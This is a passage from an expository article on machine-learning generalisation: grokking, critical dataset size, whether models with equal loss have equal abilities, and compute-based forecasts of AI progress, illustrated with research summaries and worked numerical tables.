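Less data made the delay longer. When the training set for another task, combining permutations of five objects, contained 25–30% of all the equations, removing another 1% of the equations raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, cutting the share from 30% to 25% would make generalising take five to eight times as many steps. Fitting the training set still took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and the networks eventually reached 100% accuracy on new equations.

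Within this range, longer training fully made up for missing data, which it cannot do in the language models described earlier. A likely reason is that one exact rule generates the whole table, so more examples cannot improve a network that has learned the rule. With larger training sets, test accuracy followed training accuracy closely and the delay mostly disappeared.

### Fast, overfitting and slow patterns

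In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) extend the learning-speed explanation of double descent over training time so that it also covers grokking. They also propose that the patterns a network learns emerge with increasing model size in the same way as with longer training.

Their model of learning has three patterns. A heuristic pattern develops quickly and generalises well, but may cover only some examples. An overfitting pattern develops a little later and generalises poorly. A slow pattern generalises well and eventually takes over because the training method favours it. At time t, pattern i classifies a training example correctly with probability

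p_i(t) = γ_i / (1 + e^(−α_i(t − b_i)))

This is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The constant γ_i is its maximum, α_i is the learning speed, and b_i is the time at which the curve reaches half its maximum. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does, so training accuracy is 1 minus the product of the (1 − p_i) terms.

For test accuracy, each pattern also has a score g_i between 0 and 1 for how well it generalises. If several patterns fit an example, the model averages their scores, but if one of them is the favoured slow pattern, it uses only that pattern's score.

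The next table uses invented constants in these formulas. The overfitting pattern has γ = 1, α = 1, b = 15 and g = 0, and the slow pattern has γ = 1, α = 0.2, b = 60 and g = 1. The heuristic has α = 1, b = 5 and g = 1, with γ = 0.3 in the first case and γ = 0 (no heuristic) in the second.

| Time | Training accuracy, with heuristic | Test accuracy, with heuristic | Training accuracy, without | Test accuracy, without |
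|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 30% | 1% | 0% |
| 20 | 100% | 15% | 99% | 0% |
| 40 | 100% | 17% | 100% | 2% |
| 60 | 100% | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| 80 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Test accuracy rises, falls and rises again with the heuristic, as in double descent, and rises only late without it, as in grokking. The model has four adjustable constants for each pattern, so it can only show that one mechanism could produce both curves.

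The division task contains a heuristic, since 0 divided by anything is 0. Davies and colleagues found that their network learned this early, which briefly raised its test accuracy. Its accuracy on the remaining test equations then fell below chance as it memorised the training set.

### Late generalisation along the width axis

If patterns emerge with model size as they do with training time, then size can replace t in the sigmoid formula, and grokking should also appear as networks get larger. To test this, Davies and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. They then drew a heat map of test loss by width and training step.

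At many widths, test loss fell during training, rose sharply as the network began to fit its training set, then fell again. Test loss followed the same pattern as width increased with the number of training steps held fixed. After 400,000 steps, networks of fairly small width and above had nearly perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy reached a similar level only at larger widths.

The result matches the prediction, but the prediction is less precise than Boopathy and Fiete's scale-time equivalence. It doesn't specify how much training time is equivalent to a given change in size, and Davies and colleagues chose not to commit to a particular measure of size.

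The heat map also has two possible explanations. Wide networks may learn faster, so that by step 400,000 they have completed a change that narrow ones have not. The effects of width and training time would then share a cause. Alternatively, some narrow networks may never generalise from this training set, however long they train, in which case width would have an effect that extra training time could not. The heat map stops at 400,000 steps, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Varying the amount of data provides more evidence.

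### The critical dataset size

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms, one that memorises the training examples and one that computes the general rule. Both can fit the training set, but weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that needs smaller parameters to produce equally confident answers. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

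Each new example increases the weight-decay penalty for memorisation, while the penalty for the rule stays the same however many examples there are. Suppose that memorisation adds 1 unit of penalty per example and the rule has a fixed penalty of 2,000 units. Memorisation then has the lower penalty with 1,000 examples, and the rule has the lower penalty with 3,000. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two penalties are equal, here 2,000. Stronger weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it should not change the critical dataset size, although it may change how long the network takes to generalise.

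To test the theory, Varma and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on only part of the data. Below a certain number of examples, test accuracy fell almost to zero, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. The theory had predicted ungrokking, so the result is strong evidence for it. Extra training can therefore undo generalisation if the dataset is too small.

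They also predicted that networks trained on datasets near the critical size might generalise late but only partly, which they call semi-grokking. This was harder to find. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly showed it at the end of training. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives mathematical support for the idea of a data threshold. It proves that, for a table with M × M entries, a number of random examples proportional to M log M is enough to preserve the features that generalise. The share of the table that is sufficient therefore shrinks as the table grows.

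### Four regimes of size and data

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how the critical dataset size depends on network size. On addition modulo 113, a one-layer transformer of width 32 needed about 4,000 examples to generalise almost perfectly, while one of width 64 needed about 3,000. Larger networks could also memorise more examples, so the thresholds for generalisation and memorisation move in opposite directions as model size grows, which creates four regimes.

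| Regime | Amount of training data | What happens during training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than the network can memorise | It memorises part of the data, then training and test accuracy rise together | Width 8, 3,000 examples |
| Ungrokking | Small enough to memorise, below the critical size | It memorises the data and does not generalise | Width 32, 2,600 examples |
| Semi-grokking | Small enough to memorise, near the critical size | It generalises late and only partly | Width 32, 3,000 examples |
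| Grokking | Small enough to memorise, above the critical size | It generalises late and almost perfectly | Width 64, 3,000 examples |

The name "ungrokking" is broader here than in the work of Varma and colleagues, since these networks had never generalised in the first place.

The regimes predict when a larger model will do worse. With 2,600 examples, test accuracy first rose with width, dropped to zero between widths 24 and 40, and then recovered. With 3,000 examples, accuracy only dipped, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it rose steadily. Huang and colleagues also made the task harder by squaring the sum, which should raise the critical size. As predicted, the dip at 3,000 examples became much deeper.

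For other kinds of task, the critical data size may not fall as models grow. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. As width grew from 16 to 256, the networks needed more reviews to reach the same accuracy. But Zhu and colleagues had multiplied all the starting weights by ten to produce grokking, and they note that ordinary language models, which use stronger regularisation, do not behave this way.

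### One shared cause or two

If the critical size does fall with width, some narrow networks will never generalise from a dataset that is sufficient for wide ones. That favours the second reading of the heat map, in which width has an effect that longer training cannot reproduce. However, networks near the threshold generalise extremely slowly, so stopping a run too early can make the critical size look larger than it is, especially for the networks that learn slowest. Huang and colleagues describe the duality between size and time as still unverified.

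In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured the speeds of memorising and generalising separately. They trained two-layer transformers on division modulo various primes, using half of each division table and ten random starts per setting. To time memorisation alone, they trained the same networks on equally large datasets with random answers, which have no rule to learn. The next table gives the values of their fitted formulas for division modulo 113.

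| Parameters | Epochs to memorise random answers | Epochs to generalise on division |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 2,750 | 210 |
| 250,000 | 90 | 97 |
| 500,000 | 16 | 45 |
| 1 million | 7 | 21 |

The smaller networks generalise before they memorise, so there is no delay, while the larger ones memorise first and therefore grok. Across ten primes, the network size at which memorisation and generalisation take equally long closely tracked the size at which grokking began, although grokking began at networks about 32% smaller than predicted. Many networks that were large enough to memorise the data still generalised at once, so capacity alone did not explain when grokking began.

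These results support part of the duality. The time to generalise scales as the number of parameters to the power −1.11, so doubling the network slightly more than halves the time. This is close to a rule in which only the product of size and time matters. But the time to memorise falls thirtyfold between the first two rows, and the order of memorising and generalising can reverse as size grows. A larger network is therefore not equivalent to a smaller one at a later stage of training. In the sigmoid model with size in place of time, the order stays the same.

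The exponent for size is still very uncertain, though. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a power law to 384 combinations of settings. Doubling the width reduced the time to generalise by only 17%, while doubling the share of the table used for training reduced it by 76%. The study tested at most three widths, so its exponent for size is probably less reliable than its exponent for data.

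Song and Ye's formulas also predict that grokking should disappear for large tables. For primes above about 168, no network of any size should grok in all ten runs, because learning the rule is always quicker than memorising the examples. In the experiments, consistent grokking became rarer and was absent at 193, 197 and 199, but five cases occurred between 168 and 193. The formulas predicted the trend correctly but not the exact limit. More data thus removes the delay that a larger model can create.

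Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that capacity plays a separate role. They mixed the addition task with a second task whose random answers could only be memorised. Networks then had to be about 1,570 times larger before they generalised well on addition. The random task probably used up capacity, since giving the two tasks separate parameters made generalisation appear at a smaller size. Faster learning and greater capacity both seem to help explain why generalisation can appear only at larger sizes, but only faster learning resembles extra training time.

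### How much the delay depends on the set-up

The length of the delay is partly a choice of the experimenter. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, argue that networks generalise best when the overall size of their weights is in a certain range. If the weights start too large, the network quickly fits the training set and then waits for weight decay to shrink them. If each step shrinks the weights by a fraction γ, the wait is about

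ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

steps, where w₀ is the starting size and w_c the right one. Weights that start twice too large need about 690 steps if γ is 0.001, and 6,900 if it is 0.0001. In a small test network, the time to generalise was indeed inversely proportional to weight decay. Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on handwritten digits, but only by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the starting weights. With standard settings, the networks generalised without a delay.

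*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that even linear regression with weight decay can grok, and that tuning the training settings can lengthen or remove the delay before the model generalises. The paper concludes that grokking results from particular training conditions and is not an inherent flaw of deep learning.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in the million-step run. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this as the biggest limitation of their theory, and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker tendency towards efficient circuits. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives a delay without weight decay in a simple solvable model, where the delay depends on the starting weights, the strength of the signal and the amount of data. Davies and colleagues made their heat map from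 networks with very weak weight decay, 0.00001, compared with 1 in most of the original experiments. Stronger weight decay could have moved or shortened the delay on both axes.

Jeffares and van der Schaar consider grokking largely irrelevant to practical deep learning. They point out that it mostly occurs on small algorithmic datasets, and that attempts to find the standard form in realistic settings had failed. They also note that the change looks sudden partly because it is measured by accuracy, and that it looks less abrupt in plots of the loss.

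### The search for grokking in language models

Large language models are unlikely to grok their whole training set, because they cannot memorise it. Song and Ye estimated that their transformers could store about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate nanochat, the small chat model described at the start, could store about 440 million bits. Its 11.2 billion training tokens contain about 44 billion bits that the finished model could not predict, which is 100 times as much. Even if its real capacity were several times higher, nanochat would still be well within the progression regime. Particular abilities might still appear late.

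Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints from the training run of OLMoE, an openly available model with seven billion parameters that was trained on most of its text only about once. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss had become low and stable. Performance on groups of test questions improved some time after the loss on similar training passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages the model learned later. They found no single moment at which the model began to generalise on all types of question.

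Li and colleagues' result is weak evidence for grokking. They grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so a jump in each group's score at that point is largely a result of the grouping. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise two further objections in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone, and they defined grokking by training loss without a matching set of unseen examples.

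In their own experiment, Muckatira and colleagues tested grammar in models with 35 million to 130 million parameters. The models had to give a correct sentence, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", a higher probability than an incorrect version, such as "Raymond is selling this sketches". They split the test sentences by whether the key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", had appeared word for word in the training text.

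For five of the six kinds of grammar that passed the selection criteria, the models reached 80% accuracy first on the phrases they had seen, and 100 to 900 steps later on the others. Splitting the phrases at random into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce this lag. But phrases that occur in ordinary text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier whether or not the models had seen the exact phrase.

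The lag was also far shorter than in the original experiments. Both groups reached 80% within 2,000 steps, whereas the arithmetic network needed about 1,000 times as long to generalise as to fit its training set. The lag varied between model sizes, but Muckatira and colleagues report no consistent trend, so the experiment does not test whether size and time affect generalisation in similar ways.

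## Whether models with equal loss have equal abilities

Two models with the same loss may have different abilities, because particular abilities can appear at different times while the average loss falls smoothly. For example, when a model with one billion parameters matches one with seven billion at a loss of 2.25 nats, the smaller model has trained on 27 times as much text, but the larger one has seven times as many parameters for storing information from its training text.

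### Benchmark scores that follow the loss

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, made this kind of comparison with OPT, a family of language models from Meta. They used six models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They tested copies saved during training on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two solved examples in every prompt. Larger models scored higher after training on the same amount of text, while smaller models usually scored higher after training with the same amount of compute. But when they plotted the average score against perplexity on unseen text, the curves for the different sizes largely overlapped.

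They also generated text on which small and large models disagree, choosing each word by subtracting the probabilities of a model with 30 billion parameters from those of the smallest model. The passages were grammatical but implausible. During training, the smallest model kept getting better at predicting them, while larger models improved at first and then got worse. Models with equal perplexity therefore do not make exactly the same predictions, although passages chosen to separate two models exaggerate how much this matters in ordinary text.

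Many of these comparisons set a nearly finished small model against a large one stopped early, when its learning rate was still high. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, avoided this problem by training 28 separate models, each with a learning rate that finished declining at the end of its own run. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The team also followed three longer runs, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. On 12 English and Chinese tests, models with the same training loss scored about the same, whatever their size and amount of data.

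On four of the tests, two of exam questions and two of school mathematics, scores in all three long runs stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. On the exam questions, this threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so all-or-nothing scoring was not its only cause. The 28 shorter runs stayed close to chance on these four tests, so only three models provide evidence that the threshold is the same for every size.

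In published results for Meta's LLaMA models, those with equal loss mostly performed equally well. But the largest, with 65 billion parameters, did worse than smaller models at equal loss during the first tenth of its training. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the published graphs caused this, but could not check.

The correlation between loss and score was as strong as −0.99 on some tests, but one model size could still have a modest advantage. If scores rose in a straight line from 20% to 70% as loss fell, and large models always scored three points more than small ones at the same loss, the correlation across all the models would still be about −0.99. The graphs rule out large gaps between sizes, but not small ones.

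On average benchmark results, the pattern also held for repeated text, which lets a model lower its loss without seeing any new facts. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on fresh text, on repeated text, and on paraphrases written by another model. When they plotted average benchmark results against loss on unseen text, all the runs fell on a single curve. Such small models score almost nothing on hard tests of mathematics, trivia and programming, so for those tests they measured how well the models predicted the correct answers. Qin and colleagues conclude that loss alone predicts ability. Their curves support this for averages over several tests, where a gain on trivia could cancel out a drop on programming.

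The three studies compared models trained on the same text or on text derived from it, and the pattern probably depends on that. According to *LLMs on the Line* (2025), pretraining data is the main influence on how pretraining loss relates to loss on other tasks. The shared curve also isn't necessarily simple. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of the cases they reviewed.

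### Facts favour parameters and code favours data

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. For each level, they found the model size with the lowest loss on the correct answers to factual questions and the size with the lowest loss on code. The best models for factual questions were larger and trained on less text than the best models for code. This result held on a second group of tests, which the team had set aside.

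The mix of training text could have been responsible, since about 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the mix at the lowest level of compute. A larger share of code raised the best model size for code, and a larger share of factual text did the same for facts. But when the two shares were equal, the best model size was still larger for facts. The best sizes matched only when the mix contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

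Their proposed explanation is that facts are harder to compress than the rules of a programming language. Those rules apply to every program written in the language, so a model can learn them better from more examples without using much more space. Knowing one person's birthplace is little help in predicting anyone else's, so the model has to store each new fact separately. Larger models also had a greater advantage on tests covering several programming languages than on tests of Python alone, which fits this explanation, but the study was not designed to test it.

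The models in this study had equal compute, not equal loss. But if, as the result suggests, facts gain more from parameters, relative to data, than code does, then a large model trained on little text should be better at facts and worse at code than a small model trained on much text to the same loss. The next table illustrates this with invented, exaggerated numbers. The reducible loss is 1.4/√N + 0.6/√D on facts and 0.6/√N + 1.4/√D on code, so the average is 1/√N + 1/√D, the formula from the example near the start.

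| Parameters, N | Data, D | Loss on facts | Loss on code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 16 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The real differences are probably much smaller. Roberts and colleagues found that changing the test text from code to general web text changed the best model size by at most about 50%. Suppose the best model sizes for facts and code differ by this much, and all the exponents are 0.35. Take two models with the same average loss, one with 11 times the parameters and one eleventh of the data of the other. Their losses on facts would differ by only about 6% of the reducible loss, and their losses on code by the same amount in the other direction. A difference this small could easily go unnoticed in a graph of benchmark scores, so the shared curves of Du and colleagues are compatible with some skills depending more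 on model size and others more on data. This is a rough estimate, because Roberts and colleagues found that formulas of this kind fitted individual tests poorly.

Finished models show a similar pattern. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that, within model families, knowledge scores rise with parameter count more consistently than reasoning scores do. But developers often change the training text and the design along with the size, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

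### Rare material that small models forget

A small model can fail at a task even when it has enough parameters to learn that task in isolation. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to competition with more common material in the training data.

In their simplified theory, a network of width N can hold N features, and training keeps those with the highest utility. A feature's utility is its strength times the frequency of its task. Suppose 95% of the examples come from a common task and 5% from a rare one, and the k-th feature of each task has strength 1/k². The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the first feature of the rare task has 0.05. A network with room for four features uses them all for the common task, however long it trains, while one with room for five also learns the first feature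 of the rare task.

To test this on language models, Huang and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into the text. One was to compare two arbitrary symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. Each task had 5,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. The insertion rate ranged from about one example every ten batches to about 1,000 per batch, so over 50,000 batches each training example appeared roughly once at the lowest rate and 10,000 times at the highest.

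Larger models could learn the tasks when the relevant examples appeared much less often in training. They also did better on the test examples, so they had learned the rules in addition to memorising the training examples. Showing the relevant examples more often helped too, so repetition can partly make up for having fewer parameters.

The spacing of the examples mattered even when their total number did not change. Inserting 100 examples every 100 batches worked less well than inserting one in every batch. Narrow simplified networks learned a little from each group of rare examples but lost it before the next, while wide ones kept enough to build on. The language models showed signs of the same process. In models with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often interfered with the parameters used for the comparison task, but in models with a billion they hardly did. *Memorization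 Without Overfitting* found that larger models need fewer passes to memorise most of a text, and better retention may be one reason.

The larger models in these experiments presumably had lower losses, so this is not a comparison at equal loss. But average loss barely depends on how well a model does a rare task. A model that guesses a token from 100 symbols has a loss of 4.6 nats on that token. If the task appears once in a batch of 4.2 million tokens, mastering it lowers the average loss by about a millionth of a nat. Two models could therefore differ completely on such a task, yet the difference in their losses would be too small for any experiment to detect.

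### Differences that appear after further training

The studies in which scores followed loss mostly tested models with prompts. A prompted test relies on the same next-token predictions that the loss measures. Fine-tuning also depends on how a network represents its knowledge internally, which can differ between networks that make the same predictions.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed that models with equal loss can differ in ability. They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial languages simple enough for a model to reach the lowest possible loss. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal features to identify hidden properties of the sentences, such as grammatical categories. Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones raised the classifier's accuracy by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on three datasets.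 Training further after the loss had stopped falling also raised accuracy, by 1.6% and 4.0% on two of them.

The next table compares three predictors for one of the languages. The second is a network trained with an extra objective meant to make its features less useful. The third uses the exact probabilities of the missing words as its features.

| Predictor | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
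|---|---|---|---|
| Network with ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Network with the extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The exact probabilities had the lowest loss and were the least useful for both tasks.

Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger and longer-trained networks to flatness, meaning that small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Random differences between batches keep moving a network's parameters after the loss has reached its minimum. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this movement leads towards flatter solutions. A larger network has more solutions that produce the same predictions, including flatter ones. In this setting, model size and training time have similar effects, and neither effect is visible in the loss.

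With real text, longer training can have the opposite effect. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, taken from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following them than the copy from 2.3 trillion, and over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. It performed about as well as the copy from 1.5 trillion.

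A larger OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. It had trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so it may not have reached the point where the decline begins.

The copies of OLMo-1B came from a single run and had different learning rates when they were saved, which could have affected the result. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. When they added the same amount of random noise to each model's parameters, the models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. A lower learning rate could limit the damage, but the models then often learned less of the new task.

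They explain this growing sensitivity with a two-layer linear network, which learns strong features before weak ones. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss. Noise can also disturb each learned feature, which adds about 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the width of the network and γ² is the variance of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.3, a feature of strength 1 removes 1 from the loss and adds 0.3. A later feature of strength 0.2 removes only 0.04 and adds 0.06, so from then on more pretraining makes the disturbed network worse.

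Springer and colleagues do not think their results contradict those of Liu and colleagues, because pretraining on web text rarely continues until the loss stops falling. Even while the loss is still falling, more pretraining does not always make fine-tuning worse. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models of ten sizes on records of human games and then fine-tuned them on puzzles. At each size, the models that were better before fine-tuning were also better afterwards.

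Sensitive parameters cannot explain every decline. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) studied models pretrained on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Between the 29th and 49th epochs, one model's pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, while its accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. Another model got worse even when its pretrained parameters stayed fixed and only a simple classifier learned the new task, so the features themselves must have become less useful for the tests.

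Models with equal loss can also differ in ability because of their training settings. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that had the same size and number of training tokens per parameter and differed only in weight decay. Some had similar pretraining losses but performed differently on later tasks, and in some groups the model with the lower loss did worse. Small and large models usually need different settings, so a difference between them at equal loss may come from those settings rather than from model size or data.

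## What the comparison allows forecasters to infer

Forecasters can't observe training runs far larger than any so far, so they extrapolate from small models, the course of a single run, or the trend in compute. Each method assumes that some of the resources affect generalisation in similar ways.

### From sudden learning to sudden abilities

Some writers on AI list grokking beside abilities that appeared only in larger language models, and treat both as signs that more scale brings surprises. As an argument about future models, this needs four premises:

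1. Networks sometimes improve suddenly during training.
2. The jump is in the network's ability, and not just in the score.
3. Adding parameters does what adding training steps does.
4. Large language models train under conditions that produce such jumps.

If all four hold, larger language models should suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones gave no sign of.

Sudden improvement can happen during training, as it did in the arithmetic networks. But the delay before it depends so much on the experimenter's settings that one example is weak evidence of how common it is. A list of known jumps is also weak evidence, because nobody compiles lists of abilities that improved gradually.

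Some of the suddenness comes from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. As the chance of getting each step right rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, the score rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. Scoring can't explain every case, since the threshold Du and colleagues found on exam questions remained under a different scoring method.

The inference from training time to model size is much weaker. A grokking curve follows one network through training, while a graph of ability against model size has one point for each finished network, usually scored only on new questions. A jump in that graph therefore doesn't show that any network memorised first and generalised later. The heat map of Davies and colleagues supports the inference for modular division, but Song and Ye found that the order of memorising and generalising can change, which counts against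 it. A jump over time is some reason to expect a jump over size on the same task, but a forecaster can't infer from it the size at which the jump would happen, or whether a small model would reach the same ability with more training steps.

Language models also train under different conditions, because they cannot memorise their whole training set. The lags that Muckatira and colleagues found for particular points of grammar were short.

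The argument is therefore weak, though its conclusion may still be true. Comparing models of different sizes gives better evidence, for example by showing which rare tasks small models fail to retain. A smooth loss curve is not reassuring either, because individual abilities can jump while the overall loss changes smoothly.

### Forecasts built on one number

Many quantitative forecasts are based on training compute rather than individual abilities. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, describe a method that Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. The method estimates how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a human expert's. If the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains, the model can presumably write such a paper.

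The method gets from loss to reading length through probability theory. The reducible loss equals the average evidence per token, in nats, that a perfect judge gets from human text that the model did not write it. A judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence needs about 1.76 nats of evidence on average (0.8 × ln 9). Human judges use the evidence less efficiently, by some slowdown factor, so

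tokens needed ≈ 1.76 × slowdown / reducible loss

Epoch AI polled its own staff to estimate the slowdown, which is how many times more tokens a human judge needs than a perfect judge to tell a model's text from human text. The median estimate was 53, and the 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157 nats under the corrected constants, so a perfect judge would need about 11 tokens and a human about 600. For a human to need about 5,600 tokens, the length of a typical paper, the reducible loss would have to be about 0.017 nats.

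The last step uses the Chinchilla law to convert that loss into compute, on the assumption that developers always choose the best split between parameters and fresh text. The next table shows the results for both sets of constants. Epoch AI's forecast uses the original, rounded exponents as its central estimates.

| To reach a reducible loss of 0.017 | Original constants, rounded | Corrected constants |
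|---|---|---|
| Operations, best split | 2 × 10³¹ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |
| Parameters | 83 trillion | 46 trillion |
| Fresh tokens | 41,000 trillion | 610 trillion |
| Operations if only 300 trillion tokens exist | No amount is enough | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

Correcting the constants lowers the compute requirement by a factor of about 120. With 300 trillion tokens, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the usable supply of text, a developer could still reach the target under the corrected constants by using a larger model and about 30% more compute. Under the original constants, no model would be large enough, because the data term alone would exceed the target.

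Both columns are long extrapolations. The target of 0.017 nats is smaller than the standard error of the irreducible loss (0.03). Barnett and Besiroglu think the required reading length is an even larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law. They present the result as a soft upper bound, since a model could be competent without writing exactly like a person.

Forecasters also have to allow for better algorithms when they turn a compute requirement into a date. They usually use effective compute, which is the number of operations performed multiplied by a factor for algorithmic progress. If new methods reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations, a run of 10²⁶ operations with those methods counts as 10²⁷. With its default settings in early 2024, Epoch AI's model gave 2029 as the median year for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

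Using a single compute multiplier for an improvement assumes that the improvement is worth the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Most of the smaller changes they tested were worth about the same at every scale. However, the measured gain from combining changes, including the move from LSTMs, was equivalent to 7.9 times the compute, less than the 21.7 times given by multiplying the separate gains.

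Their accounting also shows that effective compute hides the balance between model size and data. Of a 3,360-fold gain between LSTMs and the models of 2023, they attribute a factor of 3.7 to replacing Kaplan's split with Chinchilla's. Developers could get that factor by using the same number of operations to train a smaller model on more text, without inventing a better network.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) faced the same problem in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast the time horizon used by the AI evaluation group METR, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In their theory, halving compute growth also halves growth in the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, they expected models to reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

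To check the theory, Whitfill and colleagues plotted time horizon against training compute for two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation, but the curve flattened at high compute. The Llama models had all trained on the same text, so only their parameter counts differed. Whitfill and colleagues then replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla law, and the share of variation explained rose to 95%.

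With the corrected constants, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens takes 8.75 times the compute but lowers the loss as much as a 28-fold increase in compute split optimally between parameters and data. Going from 70 to 405 billion takes 5.8 times the compute and matches only about a ninefold increase. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on far more text than it could use well, so extra parameters helped it most. Thirty data points from two model families are a weak test, but they suggest that raw compute is misleading when the balance between resources changes.

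### What a hundredfold increase buys

The table shows how much the balance can matter for a developer with 100 times Chinchilla's compute. It gives the loss in nats, using the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. The last two columns assume that no new text is available, so processing ten times the tokens means ten passes over the same text, and processing 100 times the tokens means 100 passes. One column discounts repeated tokens at the rate Muennighoff and colleagues measured. The other uses the simplest overfitting penalty from Lovelace and colleagues, with ordinary weight decay.

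| Use of the extra compute | Parameters | Tokens processed | Fresh text | Repeats lose value | Repeats cause overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| Parameters alone | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.909 | 1.909 | 1.909 |
| Data alone | 70 billion | 140 trillion | 1.913 | 1.926 | 2.03 |
| Both equally | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 1.889 | 1.99 |

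Parameters and data are alike in that, with fresh text, increasing either one alone gives almost the same loss. Increasing both together removes 56% of the reducible loss, compared with 42% for parameters alone and 39% for data alone. A balanced developer could match the parameters-only model with 20 times Chinchilla's compute and the data-only model with 16 times, so the other two developers wasted about four fifths of their compute. Even an infinitely large model trained on the original text would have a loss of 1.892, which is still higher than the balanced model's.

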